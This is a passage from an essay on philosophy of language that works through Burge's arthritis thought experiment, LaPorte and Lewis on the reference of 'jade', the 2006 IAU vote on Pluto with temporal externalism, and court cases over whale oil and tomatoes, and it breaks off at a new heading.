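Donald Davidson had made this kind of mistake himself, as he relates in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He thought arthritis was inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and didn't know that gout was a form of it. When a doctor wrongly told him he had gout, he believed that he had gout but not that he had arthritis. Suppose he and a friend called Arthur, who knows what the word means, both say "Carl has arthritis". Burge would say that they express the same belief. Davidson imagines a man called Smith reporting the remark by telephone to a doctor who is trying to make a diagnosis. If Smith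 says only that both men believe Carl has arthritis, he may mislead her. He ought to add that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson takes the need for this addition to show that the simple report wasn't quite right.

Davidson grants that Burge can call the simple report true but misleading, as true reports often are. He answers that what a person means by one belief depends on what else that person believes, so there is no simple rule for reporting a single belief. He also shares the worry about self-knowledge from the chicory case, that if other people's habits determine what someone thinks, that person may not know what he thinks.

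Segal tries to show that the patient, whom he calls Alf, can't have the doctors' concept. His argument runs as follows:

1. Alf knows that his thigh isn't a joint, so he would deny that he has an inflammation of the joints there.
2. He believes that he has arthritis there.
3. He is rational, so he must express different concepts by "arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints".
4. Doctors express one concept by both expressions, because they know that the two are synonyms.
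5. Alf understands "inflammation of the joints" as doctors do, so it must be "arthritis" by which he means something else.

Burge would reject the fourth step. He holds that even an expert can doubt whether two synonyms apply to the same things. She might wonder whether a strange condition that inflames the joints for only a second or two should count as arthritis. Segal therefore constructs a case in which the expert has just one word. Bert reads an article by a rheumatologist, Mary, and misunderstands what "arthritis" means. Five years later he reads a poor photocopy of the same article and, because his eyesight is bad, thinks it is about a condition called "anthnitis". This time he understands the definition. Bert now says that anthnitis isn't arthritis, so he seems to have two concepts. But if deferring to Mary gave him her concept, he would have only one, because both of his words come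 from a single word of hers that expresses a single concept.

Buckley, in *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions*, finds an unstated principle behind this argument. Segal assumes that if a rational person accepts a sentence containing one term and on reflection denies the same sentence with another term in its place, he must express different concepts by the two terms. Joseph Owens agrees that this principle conflicts with Burge's view, but he gives up the principle rather than the view. A rational person won't knowingly accept a contradiction, but it doesn't follow that he can detect every contradiction among his beliefs by thinking about them.

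Buckley suggests solving the problem with Burge's own distinction between a *concept*, which a speaker expresses with a word, and an *explication*, the account the speaker would give of that concept if asked. Bert has one concept and two conflicting explications of it. This describes Bert well, though Segal can reply that by "concepts" he meant the explications.

The distinction is still useful to an answerer, who can predict from Bert's explications which leaflets he will read and which tablets he will think are meant for him. The shared concept determines whether what he says is true.

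Segal also explains why it sounds natural to say that Alf believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Suppose Fred says he has "rheumatism" in his wrists, and adds that the word just means inflammation of the joints. We conclude that he means arthritis, and we say he believes he has arthritis in his wrists. We don't know exactly what Alf takes "arthritis" to mean, and we have no short phrase to replace it, so we repeat his word. This explanation is plausible for many everyday reports, but it also shows how little a critic knows about the concept she attributes to Alf.

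A critic can also say that the patient's mistake is a false belief about a word. He believes, perhaps correctly, that the ailment in his wrists has spread to his thigh, but he is wrong to think that doctors call it "arthritis" there. Tim Crane's general objection to externalism would support this view. According to Marshall, who interviewed him, Crane denies that people who think about different things must have thoughts with different contents. If Crane is right, the two patients could have thoughts with the same content even though their words cover different ailments.

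McKinsey offers another interpretation, on which "He believes that he has arthritis in his thigh" is ambiguous. It may describe how the patient thinks of his ailment, or it may mean only that there is a condition, arthritis, which he believes he has in his thigh. On the second reading, he needs some way of picking out the condition, and "what doctors mean by 'arthritis'" is enough. In the other community, the same phrase picks out the wider class, which explains why the report is false there.

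McKinsey supports this with another story about Arthur. A friend hears about the condition Arthur is studying and bets that he has it in his own thigh. It seems true that the friend believes he has arthritis in his thigh, though their language has no word for arthritis. Burge's appeal to the community's word can't explain that. On McKinsey's view, though, the patient still refers to arthritis by way of the doctors' usage. He and Burge disagree about how the patient thinks, but both would tell an answerer that the patient has asked about what doctors call arthritis, while Davidson and Segal would not.

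### How the patient takes the correction

If the patient had meant tharthritis all along, he should have told the doctor that he had used the wrong word but that his belief was still true. Instead he gives up the belief and asks what else could be wrong. Burge takes this as evidence that the patient had been using the community's notion of arthritis. He says that people hold themselves to their community's standards and have a certain responsibility to its practice.

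Davidson accepts that people do this but doubts that it shows what they meant. We may hold a speaker to the ordinary meaning of his words even if he didn't have it in mind, much as we hold someone to a contract he signed without reading. Segal says that Alf keeps his concept after the conversation but its content changes, as a child's concept of belief changes while she grows up. On this view, Alf is right that he still has the same concept but wrong that his earlier belief was false.

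*Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* describes a test based on how readily a user accepts correction. By this test, a user who accepts it easily has a dim but standard understanding of the word, and one who resists it has a deviant understanding. But Burge himself wouldn't apply the test to every mistake. If somebody thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink, we don't say he believes he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast, however readily he accepts correction.

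Jackman, in *Individualism and Interpretation*, thinks that what the patient means by "arthritis" depends largely on whom he is talking to. With a doctor he relies on medical usage, and he means roughly that he has the disease doctors call "arthritis" in his thigh. When he complains to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he may mean only the pain in his knuckles and thigh. If the brothers are discussing a news report about arthritis, both may rely on public usage again. On this view, the community's usage counts because the speaker treats it as counting. Jackman thinks Davidson could accept this, since Davidson allows that experts can settle what a speaker refers to by "elm" when the speaker relies on them.

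In *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, Wikforss rejects the assumption, shared by Burge and most of his critics, that the patient's mistake is conceptual. If a different belief about arthritis always meant a different concept, she argues, Davidson and Arthur couldn't disagree about what causes it. She therefore grants that the patient has a false belief about arthritis, but treats it as an ordinary factual mistake, like a mistake about the cause. The other community may then have the same concept and a different theory, perhaps because its doctors have discovered that the disease also attacks ligaments. In that case the two patients needn't differ in what they think.

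Sawyer replies that Burge stipulates that "arthritis" applies correctly only to joints, as he is entitled to do in his own thought experiment. Wikforss had anticipated this reply, objecting that Burge can't stipulate what a word means while relying on our intuitions about real English. If Segal is right about the definition, Burge's assumption is reasonable for this word, because no discovery could show that a thigh is a joint. But when people use a word as the name of a disease, doctors might discover that the disease spreads further than anyone thought, so Wikforss's reading is hard to rule out.

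The popularity of externalism among philosophers doesn't settle what the patient means by "arthritis". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Burge's later argument about perception as the strongest ground for externalism, and someone could accept that argument and still agree with Segal about arthritis. Jackman's position explains the most with the fewest assumptions, because it allows for the patient's deference to his doctor without making him defer to everyone all the time.

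### What to take for the thigh

Suppose that before he has seen the doctor, the patient asks a pharmacist, "What should I take for the arthritis in my thigh?"

On an expert-based reading, the question rests on a mistake. Nothing in his thigh is what doctors call arthritis, so he has no arthritis there to treat. This is correct, but his thigh still hurts. Burge supposes that the patient will be relieved to hear that he can't have arthritis there. Segal sees no reason for relief, because the doctor could say this from the definition alone, without examining him, so the patient learns nothing about the state of his leg.

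On an asker-based reading, the pharmacist has to find out what the asker takes arthritis to be. If he means "whatever is wrong with my wrists", he is asking whether the tablets he takes for his wrists will help his thigh too. She can't answer that from his understanding of the word, because the answer depends on whether the two pains have the same cause.

Looking for the nature of arthritis is little help in a world-based reading, because the many conditions that produce arthritis have no common nature. The pharmacist can look for the cause of this particular pain instead. Segal ends his account by joking that Alf had rheumatoid arthritis in his hip, which had got worse and was causing *referred pain*, pain felt at a distance from its source. If so, the patient did not have arthritis in his thigh, as he said, but he was right to suspect that arthritis was causing the pain. A doctor who corrected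 his word and sent him home would have missed a good clue to the cause.

The man in the second community has the same hip and the same pain. His doctor doesn't need to correct his use of the word, but she should examine him the same way and offer the same treatment. So even if Burge is right that the two men have different beliefs, the difference affects only whether each man's usage needs correcting.

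The correction is still worth making. If the patient keeps saying he has arthritis in his thigh, the next doctor may think somebody has already diagnosed the pain, and the patient may follow advice about joints when the trouble is in a muscle. But if he is told only the correction, he may conclude that nothing is wrong.

Davidson's mistake is harder to catch because he applied the word too narrowly. Somebody with gout who shares his old belief will answer "no" to a question about arthritis on a form, and the answer won't look odd. A nurse would learn more by asking whether he has had painful or swollen joints and what other doctors have told him. A patient like the man with the theory about sofas knows that doctors restrict "arthritis" to joints, but thinks they are wrong about the disease. A scan of his hip might change his mind, but repeating the definition won't, because he already knows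 it.

The pharmacist can tell Burge's patient that doctors use "arthritis" only for joints, so he can't have it in his thigh, but that the pain may be coming from his hip. Before she recommends a painkiller, she should ask what he already takes, because taking two anti-inflammatories together could harm him. If the leg is swollen and warm, or can't bear his weight, she should send him to a doctor that day, whatever he calls the pain.

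## Jade and planet: when neither nature nor existing usage settles the answer

The pharmacist could tell Burge's patient what "arthritis" meant because doctors had agreed on a definition before the patient asked. In other cases, nobody has agreed on a definition yet, and there is more than one reasonable way to group the things in question. Somebody then has to decide what the word will cover, because learning more about the things, or about how experts have used the word, won't settle it. This happened with "planet", and perhaps with "jade".

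### Two stones under one name

People in China were carving nephrite, a tough stone with a silky feel, by around 6000 BC. Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, traces its use from earrings of that time to the jade suits in which later aristocrats were buried. The Chinese call such stones *yu*, which English speakers usually translate as "jade". Another stone reached China from Burma much later. A little arrived after its discovery in the thirteenth century, but merchants imported it in quantity only after 1784. The best of it was a translucent green, and it became a favourite at the palace.

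The French chemist Alexis Damour showed Europeans that these were different stones. The gemmologist Hughes relates that Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. In 1860 British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing, and many of its carvings ended up in Europe. Damour found that the bright green ones differed in composition from nephrite, and in 1863 he named their mineral jadeite. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, whereas jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. According to Barnes, jadeite is also denser (3.3 to 3.6 grams per cubic centimetre, against about 2.9 to 3.0) and somewhat harder, though nephrite is more difficult to break.

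In one paragraph of *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam says that the Chinese do not recognise a difference between the two minerals, and he uses jade to show what would have happened if both H2O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth. The word "water" would have covered both from the start. Visitors to Twin Earth would have said that the liquid there was the XYZ kind of water, just as we say that a green bangle is the jadeite kind of jade. He adds that if the local samples had turned out to have a great many hidden structures, those structures would have been irrelevant, and "water" would have applied to anything with enough of the familiar qualities.

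### Discovery or decision

The philosopher Joseph LaPorte thinks that Putnam got the history wrong and drew the wrong lesson from it. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, he argues that investigation often turns up several kinds that fit people's past use of a word equally well. Scientists discover what these kinds are like, but they then choose which one the word names, and that choice changes the word's meaning. On the usual view, scientists instead find out what people have been referring to all along by a word such as "water" or "mammal".

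In a 2004 review of the book, Levy illustrates this with the monotremes, the group of egg-laying animals that includes the platypus. Biologists count them as mammals. LaPorte thinks excluding them would have been equally correct, because the earlier use of "mammal" didn't settle whether an animal that lays eggs could be one. The facts about ancestry and anatomy ruled out many classifications but left more than one acceptable way to draw the boundary.

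LaPorte's most striking example is jade, which resembles a real-life Twin Earth case. As Levy reports his account, the Chinese word *yu* applied only to nephrite for thousands of years. When the Burmese stone arrived, craftsmen who knew nephrite well saw at once that it was something else. They were in the position of the visitors to Twin Earth, and if Putnam is right, they should have concluded that the new stone wasn't *yu*. But after a period of debate and uncertainty, they called it *yu* too. LaPorte concludes that either choice would have been correct, and that we could likewise choose to count XYZ as water.

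Other gems suggest that composition doesn't always decide what a gem's name refers to. People first used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, and when they found blue stones with basically the same structure, they called those topaz too. But they restricted "ruby" to red stones, even though stones of other colours have the same structure.

Levy objects that the jade example proves less than it seems to. We sometimes call koalas "bears", and nobody infers that being a bear has nothing to do with ancestry. If Chinese speakers used *yu* for jadeite in that loose way while still distinguishing the two stones whenever it mattered, what happened would be consistent with Putnam's view. So Levy wants to know how important the distinction is to them.

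A draft guide to jade from CIBJO, the World Jewellery Confederation (2026), shows that Chinese speakers have a separate name, *fei cui*, for the Burmese type of stone, so Putnam was wrong to say that they recognise no difference. But this doesn't make their use of *yu* for both types loose. English speakers distinguish oaks from elms and still call both "trees" in a strict sense. A word can cover two kinds because it stands for a broader class that includes both.

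It is hard to establish whether *yu* always stood for a broader class. Barnes says that it traditionally meant "beautiful stones" worth making into ritual objects and ornaments. An early Chinese dictionary listed jade's merits as lustre, sound, hardness, smoothness and translucence, all of which a carver could check without chemistry. If that was the meaning, jadeite was *yu* before anybody in China had seen it, and no decision was necessary. But if the geologist Wen Guang is right, the meaning changed. Barnes cites his 1989 complaint that a word once confined to tremolite, the main mineral in most nephrite, had become so broad as to be meaningless.

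Wen and a colleague analysed 268 Neolithic pieces that archaeologists had reported as jade, and found that 204 were nephrite and the rest were made of 21 other materials. This shows what Neolithic people carved and what modern archaeologists call jade, but not what anyone in 1700 would have called *yu*. The best evidence for LaPorte is the period of debate, since people don't usually debate whether a word applies to a clear case. But the meaning could have been settled even then, because people also argue about words whose meaning they haven't thought through.

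The European word "jade" has a different history from *yu*. It comes from a Spanish name for a New World stone that people wore against pains in the side. The jade of ancient Mexico and Guatemala was mostly jadeite. Europeans later used the same word for Chinese nephrite, so it had long covered both minerals by the time of Damour's analyses. Putnam's account may therefore be roughly right about "jade" but wrong about *yu*. CIBJO notes that neither word has an exact equivalent in the other language.

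Experts have not settled the question either. *Fei cui* is a rock in which jadeite is often intergrown with two related minerals, omphacite and kosmochlor. Many Chinese traders want to sell it all under one name, while others prefer to name the mineral. CIBJO takes no official position and regards neither practice as unfair, partly because the tests that separate the minerals can cost too much for a cheap stone. A shopper who asks whether a bangle is jadeite may therefore get different answers from two honest dealers. A dealer who knows the composition can tell her that the stone is mostly omphacite and that it would sell as *fei cui* in Hong Kong.

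### What pointing leaves open

The trouble over jade arises partly because people had used the word for more than one kind of stone. Even a single sample raises a difficulty, which Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Suppose somebody points at an echidna, a spiny relative of the platypus, and introduces a word for that kind of animal. The creature is an echidna, but it is also a monotreme, a mammal, a vertebrate and perhaps somebody's pet. Pointing picks out the animal but doesn't settle which of these kinds the word refers to, so Kripke's picture of a baptism must be incomplete.

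LaPorte thinks the problem can be solved, because the person who names a kind usually says what sort of kind it is. In 1905 Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* for the species to which a certain fossil belonged. The fossil also belonged to the categories of dinosaurs and big things, but neither category is a species, so the name couldn't refer to either. The description can be minimal, and Osborn didn't need to know what the animal had looked like. The teacher who introduced "water" as the same liquid as the contents of her glass solved the problem in much the same way.

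This brings back a little of the description theory, which LaPorte can accept because he holds that causal theorists never excluded descriptions altogether. But it leaves open what happens when the description is false. People who thought coral was a plant still had a word for coral, although no species of plant was in front of them. Perhaps they also had a broader description, such as "whatever sort of living thing this is", and relied on it when the first one failed. It would be hard to show that every speaker has a second description like this.

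A thin description doesn't help much with jade either. An early carver who said "the same stone as this" while holding a piece of nephrite might have meant the same mineral or the same rock. Nephrite is a rock made of tremolite or a related mineral, actinolite, in fibres that interlock like felt, and according to Barnes the minerals without the felting are not nephrite. A carver who wanted a tough stone would have had reason to care about the felting. He might equally have meant any stone that polished and rang like this one, including some that neither a mineralogist nor a geologist would group with it. LaPorte doesn't consider this a defect in the causal theory. If the speakers had left the matter open, a good theory of reference should imply that it was open.

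### Better and worse candidates

Many philosophers would rather say that some of these candidates were better than others, whatever the carver had in mind. They usually cite Lewis's *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), which answers a later argument of Putnam's that, if sound, would leave reference indeterminate.

The argument starts from the idea that our words refer to whatever would make our whole theory of the world true. But far too many ways of assigning words to things would do that. For example, we could pair off everything in the world, so that a cat called Nana goes with the Eiffel Tower. We could then let "Nana" refer to the tower and let "cat" be true of whatever is paired with a cat. "Nana is a cat" would still be true. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value, though hardly any word refers to what we thought. Adding a theory about how words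 connect to things won't help, because we can reinterpret its words too.

David Lewis replies that the world limits what words can refer to. Some classes are more *natural* than others because their members really resemble one another. He ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above "grue" things, with all of these far above a random collection. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise.) For Lewis, the most natural properties are the fundamental ones of physics, such as mass and charge. The longer the chain of definitions needed to get from these properties to a class, the less natural the class is.

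On Lewis's view, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making speakers' beliefs true against giving their words natural referents. Speakers needn't know about this rule or intend to follow it. Lewis insists that it is a condition on what words refer to, and that adding it to our beliefs as one more sentence would not settle their reference. The balance is vague, so he expects the reference of some words to remain indeterminate. If two candidates tie for best, the word refers equally to both.

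Suppose that before the Burmese stone arrived, people had used *yu* only for nephrite. Both "nephrite" and "nephrite or jadeite" would then have fitted everything they said. Nephrite alone is the more natural class, so on Lewis's proposal *yu* referred to nephrite, and those who later extended it to jadeite changed its meaning. LaPorte has to deny this, since he thinks the earlier meaning left the question open. But if people were already using *yu* for other attractive stones, the broad class of carvable stones fits their usage better than nephrite does, though it is less natural. Lewis doesn't say how to weigh naturalness against fit, so his proposal can't settle which of the two classes *yu* referred to.

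The word "jade" as Europeans used it in 1850 is a harder case still. Nephrite and jadeite seem about equally natural, and each fitted part of people's usage. If neither is the better candidate, the word's reference was indeterminate between them, in Lewis's sense. If fit with usage counts for more than naturalness, the word referred to a class containing both stones. Today "jade" clearly refers to that class, because the trade deliberately uses the word for both, and no degree of naturalness in nephrite could outweigh that.

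Putnam had already given a reason to doubt that nature alone can rank the candidates, which is that the *importance* of a property depends on our interests. Structure usually matters most for "water", but a Martian animal that looked like a tiger and had silicon chemistry might or might not count as a tiger, depending on the context. A defender of Lewis can answer that people's interests show up in their usage, which Lewis already weighs against naturalness. That is a fair reply, but it implies that naturalness works best as a tie-breaker. Naturalness helps explain why "gold" never meant "gold or pyrites", but it gives a dealer little help in deciding whether to call a bangle "jade".

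### The vote in Prague

With jade, usage drifted and the trade followed it. With "planet", a professional body tried to settle the matter in an afternoon.

The word "planet" originally meant "wanderer", a light that moves against the background of the stars. For much of the twentieth century, people didn't need a stricter definition because they agreed on a list of planets, to which astronomers had added Pluto in 1930. From 1992, astronomers found many more bodies in the same region beyond Neptune, including one about as big as Pluto, now called Eris. They had to either accept more than nine planets or reconsider whether Pluto belonged on the list.

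The International Astronomical Union (IAU) took this up at its meeting in Prague in August 2006. The IAU's *Draft Resolution 5 for GA-XXVI* (2006), published on 16 August, based the definition on whether a body's own gravity was strong enough to make it nearly round. The Space Review's *Inside the planet definition process* describes a poster showing the resulting Solar System of twelve planets. The three additions were Eris, the asteroid Ceres and Pluto's moon Charon.

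Eight days later the members adopted a different definition. A planet is a celestial body that:

- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto is round and orbits the Sun, but it shares its region with many other bodies, so it fails the last condition. The IAU classified it as a "dwarf planet". Schilling reported at the time, in *Planets and Dwarf Planets*, that the majority explicitly intended a dwarf planet not to count as a planet. The members also rejected a resolution to rename the eight planets "classical planets", which would have made it easy to treat dwarf planets as another kind of planet.

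*Pluto Demoted*, a report on Space.com, says only 424 astronomers took part in the vote. In it, Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, complained that this was less than 5 per cent of the world's astronomers and that the definition was technically bad. The vote also has less force than a court's ruling on a classification. The IAU (2006) explained beforehand that its resolutions are non-binding, though they represent the consensus of its members. A member of the drafting committee expected a later committee to return to the question. That October the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), a society of American planetary scientists, told teachers that scientists in its field definitely did not all agree.

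Stern and others prefer the *geophysical definition* that Kirby Runyon, Stern and colleagues set out in 2017. It defines a planet as any body that is massive enough to be round and has never undergone nuclear fusion, whatever it orbits, so large moons, including ours, qualify. This definition suits scientists who study volcanoes, ice and atmospheres, because what happens on a round body depends more on its size and make-up than on its neighbours. The IAU's definition suits those who study how the Solar System formed and how its bodies affect one another's motion.

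The IAU's 2006 definition applies only to bodies that orbit the Sun, so it leaves out the thousands of planets around other stars, and it doesn't state how clear a neighbourhood has to be. In 2024 Jean-Luc Margot, Brett Gladman and Tony Yang proposed a definition that keeps the IAU's approach but fixes both problems. It counts as a planet any body that orbits a star, or a failed or dead star, and has a mass between 10<sup>23</sup> kilograms and thirteen times that of Jupiter. Mercury is above the lower limit and Pluto well below it.

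| Rule | Is Pluto a planet? | Planets in the Solar System |
|---|---|---|
| List taught in schools before 2006 | Yes | 9 |
| IAU draft of 16 August 2006 | Yes | 12 |
| IAU definition of 24 August 2006 | No | 8 |
| Geophysical definition, 2017 | Yes | More than 100 |
| Mass limits, 2024 | No | 8 |

People who accept different rows of this table can agree about the mass, shape and orbit of every body in the Solar System. Lewis's test doesn't settle which rule to use either, because roundness and dominance of an orbit are both real physical features with clear causes. The list of nine does worst on that test, since it includes Pluto and omits Eris only because of when they were discovered.

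### Was Pluto a planet in 1950?

Suppose a schoolteacher in 1950 wrote "Pluto is a planet" on the blackboard. If "planet" was a natural kind term, whether she was right depends on which shared feature of the clear examples defines the kind. They all dominate their orbits, and if that is the defining feature, Pluto was never a planet and the astronomers of 2006 corrected a mistake, as chemists might correct one about gold. But the clear examples are also round, and astronomers who grouped them by shape would have kept Pluto. Nothing anybody did or intended in 1950 seems to favour one feature over the other.

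Henry Jackman, who doubted that the American's word "chicory" would change its reference so easily, proposes to fill this gap with *temporal externalism*, the view that later usage helps determine what people referred to earlier. In *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, Jackman (1999) starts from the idea that speakers take themselves to share a practice that continues over time. If present members of a community can help fix what a word refers to, he sees no reason to exclude future members, even when their usage develops partly by accident.

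On Jackman's view, what a word referred to in 1950 may depend on later events, without those events causing anything in the past. Similarly, we can truly say that a woman in Virginia gave birth to the first president of the United States in 1732, but only because her son became president in 1789.

The view makes sense of how we report what people used to say. If a naturalist in 1780 wrote that all mammals bear live young, we would say that he was mistaken, because the platypus lays eggs. But if LaPorte is right, nothing in the usage of 1780 settled whether an egg-layer could be a mammal. Jackman, in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, argues that we regularly credit past speakers with more definite meanings than their own usage could support. We must then either let later use contribute to what they meant, which Jackman prefers, or deny that meaning rests on use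 at all. LaPorte can reply that we are only reading our own refined sense of "mammal" back into an old book.

An obvious objection is that hardly anybody believes future events help settle what they mean today. Jackman, in *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, answers that this confuses people's general beliefs about meaning with what they do when they interpret one another. He thinks a theory has to explain the practice, which people may themselves describe badly.

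*Temporal Externalism* (2003) discusses and rejects two more objections. Jessica Brown had argued that the view has implausible consequences for what biologists and other classifiers can know. If a decision next century helps to fix what "mammal" covers now, a biologist with perfect evidence about an animal might still be wrong to call it a mammal, and she could not discover the mistake today. The other objection involves two communities that are exactly alike today, with the same dispositions to apply and correct their words, but that later come to use them differently by chance. The view implies that their words already differ in what they refer to, which will seem strange to anyone who thinks that present dispositions settle reference.

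Jussi Haukioja tries to meet this kind of worry in *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019). He allows that speakers' dispositions matter, and points out that speakers may be disposed to let something else settle what a word applies to. Putnam's speakers leave it to the nature of the liquid. Some speakers may likewise leave it to later developments in their community, and Haukioja argues that this can make temporal externalism true of some natural kind terms. On this version, the two communities have the same disposition, but each leaves the matter to its own later developments, which differ. Whether users of a given word have such a disposition is then a question of fact.

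Jackman counts only changes in usage that people make for *epistemic* reasons, because they have learned something, and leaves out those they make for *pragmatic* reasons, because a new usage is more convenient. Astronomers had both kinds of reason for the 2006 vote on Pluto. They had learned that Pluto was one of a crowd, which is a good reason to group it with its neighbours, but not to withhold the word "planet" from the whole group. The previous week's draft shows this, since it was based on the same facts and would have kept Pluto as a planet. So even a temporal externalist could deny that the vote made the blackboard wrong.

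A further difficulty is that usage can always change again. If a later assembly made Pluto a planet again, the teacher's sentence would presumably have been true after all, but another revision could reverse that. Jackman could appeal to the usage it would be most reasonable to settle on eventually, but there may be no such usage for "planet", because different branches of astronomy have good reasons to define it differently.

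The way people speak about the change also counts against applying the new definition to earlier uses of "planet". Derek Ball's *Relativism, metasemantics, and the future* (2020), which defends a form of temporal externalism, treats later retractions as part of what fixes the content of an earlier claim. People who learn that a nugget is pyrites retract their claim that it was gold, and nobody calls it "former gold". But Schilling's report on the day of the vote called Pluto "the former planet", and the headline on Space.com said that it was no longer a planet. Journalists' phrases are weak evidence, but they suggest that most people thought the vote changed the rule only from then on. When the teacher wrote, "planet" was accepted as applying to Pluto, and the most natural verdict is that what she wrote was true.

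She was probably wrong about Pluto's mass. Around 1950 astronomers thought Pluto might have a tenth of the Earth's mass, but it has only about 0.2 per cent. If she told her class that Pluto was nearly as massive as Mars, she made a factual mistake, and no vote could have made her claim true.

### How many planets are there?

A man who left school in 1985 asks how many planets there are. He learned nine, and he has heard that the number changed. "Eight" is the right short answer, because today's textbooks and quizzes follow the IAU. But if he hears only the number, he may wonder what happened to the ninth planet. An AI can explain in one more sentence that Pluto is still there, and that astronomers moved it to another category in 2006 after finding many similar bodies near it.

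To find out whether an asker like him is using an outdated rule or is mistaken about what the Solar System contains, an answerer can describe it without using the word "planet". There are eight large bodies, each dominating its own orbit, and a belt of smaller ones beyond Neptune that includes Pluto and Eris. If he accepts all that and still says there are nine planets, he is only applying the old list, and he needs to hear about the new rule. If he is surprised because he thought Pluto was alone out there, or had turned out not to exist, he needs to hear about the belt, because telling him the IAU's definition wouldn't correct that mistake.

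The same number may also be right for one purpose and wrong for another. His daughter should write "eight" in her homework, but if he is settling an old argument about a 1985 quiz, "nine" still deserves the point. A planetary scientist who has just called Pluto a planet in a lecture knows the IAU's definition and rejects it, so quoting it to her would not help.

If a child asks how many planets there are in the whole universe, astronomers would tell her that they have found thousands around other stars and expect there to be billions in our galaxy alone. They would be using "planet" in a sense that everybody in the field understands but that the 2006 Prague resolution did not define. By the letter of that resolution, the answer would be eight, since nothing that orbits another star qualifies.

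## Whales and tomatoes in court: choosing between experts and ordinary users

Someone who asks how many planets there are can be given two numbers and the reason they differ. But a court has to pick one reading, because a merchant either owes a penalty or doesn't, and judges usually can't ask the legislators what they meant. Judges also have to explain their choice, so their opinions are a good source of arguments about whether a word should follow expert or ordinary usage.

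### Three barrels of whale oil

In 1818 New York required inspectors to gauge, check and brand all fish oil sold in the state, so that the public wouldn't buy contaminated oil. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* gives the penalty for evading inspection as $25 a barrel. Samuel Judd had bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil. James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty, and Judd answered that whale oil wasn't fish oil. The Mayor's Court in New York City heard the case over the last two days of the year.

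Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former US senator, testified for Judd that a whale was "no more a fish than a man". He said only lawyers and politicians still claimed otherwise. Maurice's lawyers produced evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture.

In his book about the trial, the historian D. Graham Burnett (2009) describes four groups that could claim to know what a whale is: ordinary New Yorkers, naturalists trained from books, whalemen and fishermen, and merchants who traded in whale and fish products. The lawyers shifted the argument from what a whale is to who knows what a whale is. According to Burnett, each group had a plausible account that suited its occupation. Whalemen had practical experience of the animals, while merchants relied on fine distinctions that mattered in the factory and the market. The naturalists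 had formal learning, but Burnett describes their classifications as still messy and contested, so Mitchill probably overstated how far they agreed. A juror who wanted to defer to the experts would first have had to decide which of these people to treat as experts.

The law was about "fish oil", and a phrase needn't cover exactly what its parts suggest. Oysters are called shellfish, though nobody thinks they are fish. A juror could have accepted all of Mitchill's anatomy and still found that traders used "fish oil" for whale oil, or thought whales were fish and found that traders didn't. The oil trade's usage was therefore better evidence of what the law covered than the anatomy of whales. The law's purpose also counted against Judd, since whale oil can be contaminated like any other oil.

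The jury took fifteen minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but the judge, Richard Riker, put off his decision because he knew that a new oil bill was before the legislature. The new law required inspection only of oil from fish livers. Riker took this as implicit confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused the new trial. His inference was weak, because legislators may also rewrite a law to correct a jury's misreading. Maurice soon resigned as inspector because the new law left the post worth too little to keep.

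### Tomatoes at dinner

In the spring of 1886 John Nix and his partners imported tomatoes from the West Indies. The Tariff Act of 1883 charged a 10 per cent duty on vegetables but let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, the customs collector at the port of New York, charged the duty on the tomatoes. The importers paid under protest and sued to recover the money, and the case reached the US Supreme Court in 1893 (the opinion is on FindLaw).

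At the trial, the importers' lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables". He then asked two men who had sold both for thirty years whether the words had any special meaning in the trade. Neither thought so. One added that traders applied "fruit" only to plants or parts of plants that contain seeds. His remark implies that every fruit has seeds, but not that everything with seeds is a fruit, so it helped the importers less than it might seem. Hedden's lawyer read out the definitions of "pea", "egg plant", "cucumber", "squash" and "pepper", which all have seeds and are usually considered vegetables. The importers' lawyer replied with the definitions of "potato", "turnip" and five others. Neither side offered any further evidence.

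Justice Horace Gray, writing for the Court, reasoned as follows:

1. Nobody had shown that "fruit" or "vegetables" had a special meaning in trade, so the words had to take their ordinary meaning.
2. Judges know the ordinary meaning of English words without evidence, and a dictionary only helps their memory and understanding.
3. Botanically, a tomato is the fruit of a vine, but so are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas.
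4. In the language of people who sell and eat such food, all of these are vegetables. They grow in kitchen gardens, and people usually eat them at dinner with the soup, fish or meat and not as dessert.

Gray compared the importers' argument to an earlier attempt to class beans as seeds. In that case, the Court had answered that walnuts are also seeds in the language of botany, but not in commerce or common speech.

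Gray turned to ordinary meaning only because nobody had proved a special trade meaning, so the ruling was not simply a victory for ordinary people over experts. If the two witnesses had testified that dealers classed tomatoes as fruit, the importers would have had a much better case. The Court would have listened to experts on selling vegetables, but it declined to follow botanists, whose classification had little to do with customs duties on food.

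A world-based reading wouldn't have settled the case either. A tomato is botanically a fruit, but "vegetable" doesn't name a botanical kind, so botany can't establish that a tomato is *not* a vegetable. The tariff required two classes that didn't overlap, and people's eating habits roughly provide them. Gray's test would put rhubarb with the fruit, because people stew the stalks for dessert.

Gray's second step is less convincing. He assumed that a judge can tell what a word ordinarily means by consulting his own sense of English. That assumption is probably right for "tomato". But competent speakers disagreed in the experiments on "water", and each of them could have felt equally sure.

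### A bee under the Fish and Game Code

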